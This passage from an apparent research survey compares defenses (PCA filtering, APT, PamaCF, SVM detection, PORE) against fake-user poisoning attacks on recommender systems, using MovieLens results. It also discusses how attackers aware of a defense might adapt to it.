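Across all twelve combinations of attack and victim on MovieLens, the PCA filter lowered the hit ratio by an average of 5 percent, APT by 8 percent and PamaCF by 13 percent. These reductions are much smaller than those on Gowalla, where the targets had appeared on no user's list before the attack and all of their exposure came from fake users. The MovieLens targets already had some exposure, which a defense is not meant to remove.

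Xie and colleagues don't give the hit ratio without an attack with these results. Elsewhere they report that the unrolled attack raises HR@10 by 16 percent on matrix factorization and 22 percent on LightGCN, which implies values before the attack of about 0.0108 and 0.0152. If those values apply here, PamaCF removed between about a third and a little over half of the exposure that the attacks added. The estimate is rough because a difference of 0.0006 corresponds to only about four of the 6,014 users.

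In their group-attack experiments with popular films as targets, the gap between women's and men's top-10 hit ratios on matrix factorization was 0.0112 without an attack and 0.0362 with SharpAP. PamaCF reduced the gap to 0.0234, again removing about half of the increase caused by the attack.

A better attack more than offset any of these defenses. For both victim models in the table, SharpAP got the target items to more users when PamaCF defended the model than the original unrolled attack did when the model had no defense.

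### Attackers who know about the defense

None of these experiments let the attacker recompute the fake users to get around the defense. Fang et al. made the fake users' ratings look natural in advance, but did not optimize them against the SVM. Zhang et al. and Xie et al. used fake users computed without modeling the defenses. The measured reductions therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know which defense the site uses, or doesn't respond to it.

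Attackers may not find it hard to adapt to these defenses. To attack a site that uses PamaCF, the attacker could train the surrogate with the same adversarial loss and unroll that training. To get past a detector, the attacker could train a copy of it and discard any profile that the copy flags. Huang and colleagues' SVM missed 23 percent of the poison model's fake users at an attack size of 5 percent. At that rate, the attacker would have to generate about 200 profiles to get 47 that pass, which would take roughly four times the computation. The site could retrain its detector on the new profiles, and the attacker could then repeat the process.

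*PORE* (2023) avoids this cycle by proving that a certain number of each user's original recommendations will stay on the list, no matter how a limited number of fake users rate items.
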